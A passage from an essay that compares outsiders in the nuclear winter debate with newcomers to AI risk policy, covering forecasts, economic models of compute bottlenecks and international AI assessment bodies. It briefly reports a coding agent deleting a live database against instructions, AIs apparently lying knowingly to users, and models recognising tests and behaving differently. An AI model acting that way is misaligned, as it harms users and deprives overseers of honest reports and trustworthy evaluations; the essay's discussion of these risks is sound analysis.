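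*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a GCRI paper by Seth Baum and three colleagues, draws on biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Its nuclear lesson concerns the race to build the bomb, but its general conclusions fit nuclear winter well. It concludes that the severity of a risk may not be enough to make anyone act, and that efforts to reduce a risk often need the support of those who stand to lose. It also concludes that people's incentives and outlook affect how they see a risk, perhaps most of all when its size is uncertain. Weinberger's Pentagon and the weapons laboratories could be examples. Nobody seems to have compared how newcomers to nuclear strategy and AI risk won or lost credibility, so the comparisons that follow are inferences from the two histories.

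### Who counts as a newcomer?

It is not obvious who corresponds to the atmospheric scientists in the case of AI. If the established experts are strategists, diplomats and defence officials, the outsiders are the computer scientists and philosophers who tell them that AI could cause a catastrophe. But those computer scientists and philosophers now have their own field, "AI existential safety", whose history Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone trace in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. If researchers in that field are the established experts, the outsiders are economists, safety engineers and social scientists.

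| | Nuclear winter, 1983 | AI researchers enter security policy | Other disciplines enter AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established experts | Strategists and weapons physicists | Strategists, diplomats and officials | AI safety researchers and AI companies |
| Newcomers | Atmospheric and planetary scientists | Computer scientists and philosophers | Economists, safety engineers and social scientists |
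| What they added | Smoke from burning cities | AI that people cannot control | Limits on how fast AI improves and spreads, and the organisations around it |
| Usual effect on the estimated danger | Larger | Larger | Often smaller or slower to arrive |
| Who holds the missing data | Governments | AI companies | AI companies, and the firms that use AI |

The middle column looks most like 1983. Sagan used a finding about smoke to draw conclusions about warheads in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) used forecasts about AI to propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks is a computer scientist, Schmidt a former head of Google and Wang the founder of an AI data company. Under their scheme, each great power would know that its rivals could sabotage its computing centres if it tried to gain sole control of superintelligence.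 Others have borrowed from nuclear institutions. The UN Secretary-General proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the American agency that regulates nuclear plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Foreign-policy specialists have objected, as Wohlstetter did to Sagan's allies. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the risk of extinction will not deter a race to build superintelligence, because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. The objection is serious because an AI race differs from self-assured destruction, in which a leader considering a nuclear first strike can avoid the soot by not attacking. A government that leaves an AI race may lose to its rival, and the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway.

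Let $G$ be the gain from winning the race, $D$ the loss if the rival wins, and $L$ the loss in a catastrophe. If $p_1$ is the chance of catastrophe when the government races and $p_0$ the chance when it leaves the race to its rival, then racing looks worthwhile when

$$G + D > (p_1 - p_0)L$$

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if both countries race and 25 percent if only the rival does. Even a government that accepts the warning then weighs a difference of 5 percentage points against everything it might gain or lose by racing. Sagan needed leaders to believe him, but AI researchers also need leaders to expect that restraint will make a difference, which probably means that rivals must agree to hold back too. Hendrycks and his co-authors try to solve this by letting each side stop the other. Their proposal depends on whether a state could detect a dangerous project in time and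 disable it without starting a war.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-documented case of other disciplines entering AI risk began in April 2025, when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Both are computer scientists at Princeton, as Prospect notes, but they brought in a theory from outside their field about how inventions spread through a society.

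In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that AI affects the economy in stages. Researchers first develop a new capability, such as a language model. Companies then build it into products, such as an editor that writes computer code. A few people start to use the products, and only later do workers, firms and laws adapt to them. Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products", and testing a model does not show whether the product will be useful. The slowest stage sets the pace, so AI could improve quickly while its effects on the economy take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but not all at once.

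"AI as Normal Technology" concluded that governments should make society more resilient and avoid drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, points out that this argument does not count against laws on the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes or lost jobs. The reviewer also praises the title as a slogan but expects people to misinterpret it. "Nuclear winter" was a good slogan with the same drawback. People argued over whether the cooling deserved the name "winter" when the more important question was whether crops would fail.

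The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the same month it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves very fast and takes over much of its own development. In the reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any calculation of what it cannot do would be "moot".

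The two sides were therefore arguing about different parts of the process. The history of earlier technologies, such as how long factories took to adopt electric motors, is probably the best guide available if the loop does not happen, but it tells us little about what follows if it does. A guide to the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply on the LessWrong forum, suggested that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true of some readers, but it does not show that the essay is wrong about AI, just as Sagan's politics did not show that he was wrong about soot.

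The two groups then wrote an article together, which Sagan and Teller never did. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they still disagreed about whether AI would radically transform the world within a decade. But they agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that more transparency and auditing would help. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can agree on modest measures without first settling how large the danger is.

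### Economists, safety engineers and social scientists

Economists have made the self-improvement loop easier to study. AI research needs both researchers and computers to run experiments on. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, there could soon be millions of them, but the supply of computer chips would grow much more slowly. So the pace depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for scarce computing. A standard formula for this is

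$$Y = \left[aC^{\rho} + (1-a)R^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $Y$ is the rate of progress, $C$ the computing, $R$ the research labour, $a$ the weight given to computing, and $\rho$ a measure of how easily one replaces the other. Start with $C$, $R$ and $Y$ all equal to 1, hold the computing fixed, and let $R$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, progress speeds up only to $a^{1/\rho}$. With $a$ at one half, that is about 6 times when $\rho$ is −0.4 and 32 times when it is −0.2. If $\rho$ is positive, there is no ceiling.

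In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing. In one version of their model researchers could do so fairly easily, but in a second, which accounted for the growing size of experiments, they could not. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research group Forethought, had argued earlier that year that a shortage of computing probably would not stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages. The economists' work does not refute him, but it recasts a disagreement between worldviews as a question about a quantity that people can try to measure. The answer depends heavily on a few poorly known numbers, as nuclear winter predictions did on fuel loading and soot.

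The engineer Roel Dobbe raised a different objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his response to the first International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. Dobbe comes from system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents involving software for decades. It treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, operators, managers and rules, so a model that works as intended can still be part of an unsafe hospital. He wanted AI researchers to include the people and rules around a model in their analysis from the start. He acknowledged that the report had recognised a need for system safety methods, so the established experts were at least partly open to his criticism.

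In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Farrell and the statistician Shalizi criticised writers who imagine that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks, will dissolve human institutions. Like Dobbe, they focus on the institutions in which people use AI. Their argument does not settle whether a very capable system could escape institutional control, but those who predict such an escape need to explain how it would happen.

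### The missing step

The best reason to listen to outsiders is that Crutzen and Birks noticed the smoke. An established field may model some causes well but leave out others that matter, and someone trained elsewhere may see what is missing without knowing much about the rest.

The stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe between an invention and its effects could be missing steps of this kind. Self-improvement could be another, missing from the account of an economist who assumes that AI will spread like earlier technologies. But the consequences of these omissions are harder to calculate. The TTAPS group could calculate the cooling from a known mass of smoke because radiation follows the same laws on Mars and Earth. There is no comparable law for predicting how long a bank will take to trust an AI system, or what a system much more capable than people would do. An AI researcher or an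 economist may therefore find a real omission and still be unable to say how much it matters.

An outsider's contribution can also make a danger look smaller, as adding oceans and winds to later climate models did for nuclear winter. An economist who finds a bottleneck in AI development may be making the same kind of correction. Adding the self-lofting of smoke made nuclear winter look worse, so whether an outsider raises or lowers a risk estimate is a poor guide to whether the outsider is right.

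### Data that outsiders cannot see

The TTAPS group didn't need the secret targeting plans to calculate what would happen if certain cities burned, and anyone could repeat the calculation with a different list of cities. Access to data remains a problem in nuclear winter research. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, critics complained that others can't reproduce the Los Alamos soot study because its data and code are hard to obtain.

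This problem is worse for outsiders who study AI. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the public often learns little about how it was trained. The TTAPS group could work from an assumed list of cities, but somebody without access to an AI model can't substitute an assumed one. This gives researchers at the companies an advantage, including when they advise governments. The newcomers of 1983 lacked the secret data, whereas computer scientists entering security policy may come from the organisations that hold the secret information about AI. Officials then depend on experts whose employers have a large stake in the advice.

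Economists can get the data they need more easily, because they can survey firms and workers about their use of AI. Their evidence is therefore stronger on today's products than on models that nobody outside AI companies has seen.

### Publicity before review

Sagan wrote about nuclear winter in *Parade* before *Science* had published the calculations, and AI researchers sometimes go to the press first too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project gave the news site Axios an early look at an essay calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that US Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. Most journal articles do not get attention from officials that senior.

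But the complaint about *Parade* only partly applies here. Its readers had to wait for the assumptions, while the AI Futures Project published its detailed forecasts of timing and capabilities along with its scenario. Anyone could attack them at once, and many people did. The project also had no journal paper to wait for, and Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay through a university institute rather than a scientific journal. In this field much of the review happens in public, after publication. That is fast and open, but nobody has to correct an error before it reaches millions of readers, as the TTAPS reviewers did when they corrected the density of smoke.

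*Big bang, low bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, argues that the greater the potential damage, the less evidence people should need before they take a risk seriously. This is essentially Sagan's arithmetic about future generations in shorter form, and it is a good argument for paying attention, but it does not lower the bar for every remedy. Measures such as food reserves or independent audits are worth having even if the risk turns out to be small. A 90 percent cut in warheads or a delay of superintelligence until 2040 could do serious harm of its own, so the case for either must weigh the dangers of acting against the dangers of not acting.

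Sagan had also tied his warning to a drastic remedy. The evidence from the 1980s is too weak to show that separating the two would have changed American policy, but the joint article in Asterisk shows that opponents can find common ground when they discuss smaller measures.

### Interests on both sides

AI companies profit from selling their systems, so they have a reason to play down the dangers. They may also benefit from describing their products as powerful enough to be dangerous, since investors like powerful products. Campaigners depend on donations from people who are worried about AI, and sceptics sell books and newsletters. Because it is easy to find a motive for any position, motives are weak evidence about who is right.

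In the nuclear winter studies of the 1980s, a scientist's employer was a poor predictor of their results. A fair reader of AI research should therefore examine the assumptions behind a company's test before considering the company's motives. Readers can only do this if the company publishes enough detail about the test.

Institutions can still influence which questions people ask in public. According to Kurtulik, NASA would not let the nuclear winter scientists use the words "nuclear war", and a conference talk they had planned was cancelled as a result. Companies could similarly limit what their AI researchers say about a product. Independent researchers are freer to speak but often know less about the newest systems, so relying on either group alone would be a mistake.

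### What AI tests can settle

The largest difference between the two cases is that researchers cannot test nuclear winter directly. They can burn a test building, fly through bushfire smoke or simulate the Hamburg firestorm, but they cannot observe what 150 Tg of soot would do to the climate. This is partly why the dispute has lasted over forty years.

AI researchers can run a real system thousands of times, change one condition and run it again. They also have incidents to study. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. That November the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Sceptics can no longer dismiss such failures as science fiction, and predictions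 of them can be shown to be right or wrong within months.

This should make disputes about AI easier to settle, but only for existing systems, and the most severe predictions concern systems more capable than any yet built. Prospect quotes Kokotajlo on AIs that appear to lie to their users: "we're pretty sure they knew that the thing they were saying was false." If his interpretation is right, the tests have found a worrying tendency, but they have not shown that a future system would use it to seize power. Similarly, the Australian fires confirmed that smoke lofts itself but did not show how much soot would rise from Karachi. AI tests also have a problem that smoke measurements do not, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A good result may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing the test.

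Reassuring results can also change what people do. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked specialists whether studies of limited wars, too small to cause an irreversible nuclear winter, might make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Hatz describes a similar effect in a model of an AI race by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending more on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to report what a test did not cover along with what it found.

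People can also check AI forecasts by waiting. The AI Futures Project expected the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow change over decades, so both groups can gain or lose credibility as the years pass. The TTAPS group had no such chance, because testing its forecast would have required a nuclear war. Even when waiting is possible, a forecast of catastrophe may come true too late for anyone to use the confirmation.

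### Two bodies that assess AI

Governments set up joint assessments of AI much sooner than they did for nuclear winter. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who did some of the early work on modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations chose representatives for its advisory panel. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending particular policies.

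The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. They serve in a personal capacity for three years and are to produce a summary report every year. Their mandate covers only non-military AI, which excludes much of what Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote about. The omission is odd to anyone who thinks rivalry between armed states is the main danger.

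The safety report has the advantages of a narrower subject and a team that already knows the technical literature. The UN panel has members from many regions and disciplines, so it is better placed to hear from economists and social scientists, but it must also satisfy governments that disagree about what AI is for. The UN's separate panel on nuclear war has 21 members and a single report due in 2027. A yearly report suits AI better because a two-year review could be out of date when it is published.

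Neither AI body can make a company hand over an unreleased model, so both depend largely on published research and on what companies choose to share. They could also repeat a weakness of the 1985 committees on nuclear winter, which consulted many of the same experts as each other. If the two AI bodies agree in 2027 after consulting the same people, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears.

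The National Academies proposed that rival groups studying nuclear winter run their models with the same inputs. This approach could be more informative than another committee. An AI company and its critics could test the same model on the same tasks and publish the results, whatever they were. Economists and AI researchers could each forecast the model's effects on a particular industry, after agreeing on how to score the forecasts. These exercises would show whose methods work on questions that people can answer now, though they would not show what a superintelligence would do.

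### Why one case is not a rule

The nuclear winter case can support opposing advice about outsiders. Those who want governments to listen to them can point out that weapons experts overlooked the smoke, while those who want governments to be cautious can cite the −25°C figure in *Parade* and Sagan's mistaken warning about the Kuwait oil fires. Both accounts are accurate, and some of the same people appear in both.

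The lesson also depends on when the case is judged. The atmospheric scientists looked influential in 1984, nearly forgotten in 2000 and worth another look in 2025, so a rule drawn from the case at one of these dates would have needed revision by the next.

Even with a fixed date, it is hard to say what caused the loss of credibility, because Sagan's publicity, his demand for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the milder estimates of 1986 and the end of the Cold War came within a few years of one another. There is also no comparison case in which Sagan waited for *Science* to publish the findings before publicizing them. Hatz reports that scholars who draw on nuclear history for AI acknowledge the same limits: they have one case, cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, and rely on a historical record that may be biased.

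Nuclear winter is also a famous case, so it may not be typical of what happens when outsiders study a risk. A fair test would need forgotten cases too, including newcomers who were wrong and those who were right but ignored. It might include the chemists who warned in 1974 that spray-can gases would damage the ozone layer, and the astronomers who persuaded policymakers to take asteroids seriously. Researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at how they ended, and record for each one what the outsiders added, who held the data and whether anyone could test the claim. A few dozen such histories might show how often an outside discipline improves the estimate of a catastrophic risk.
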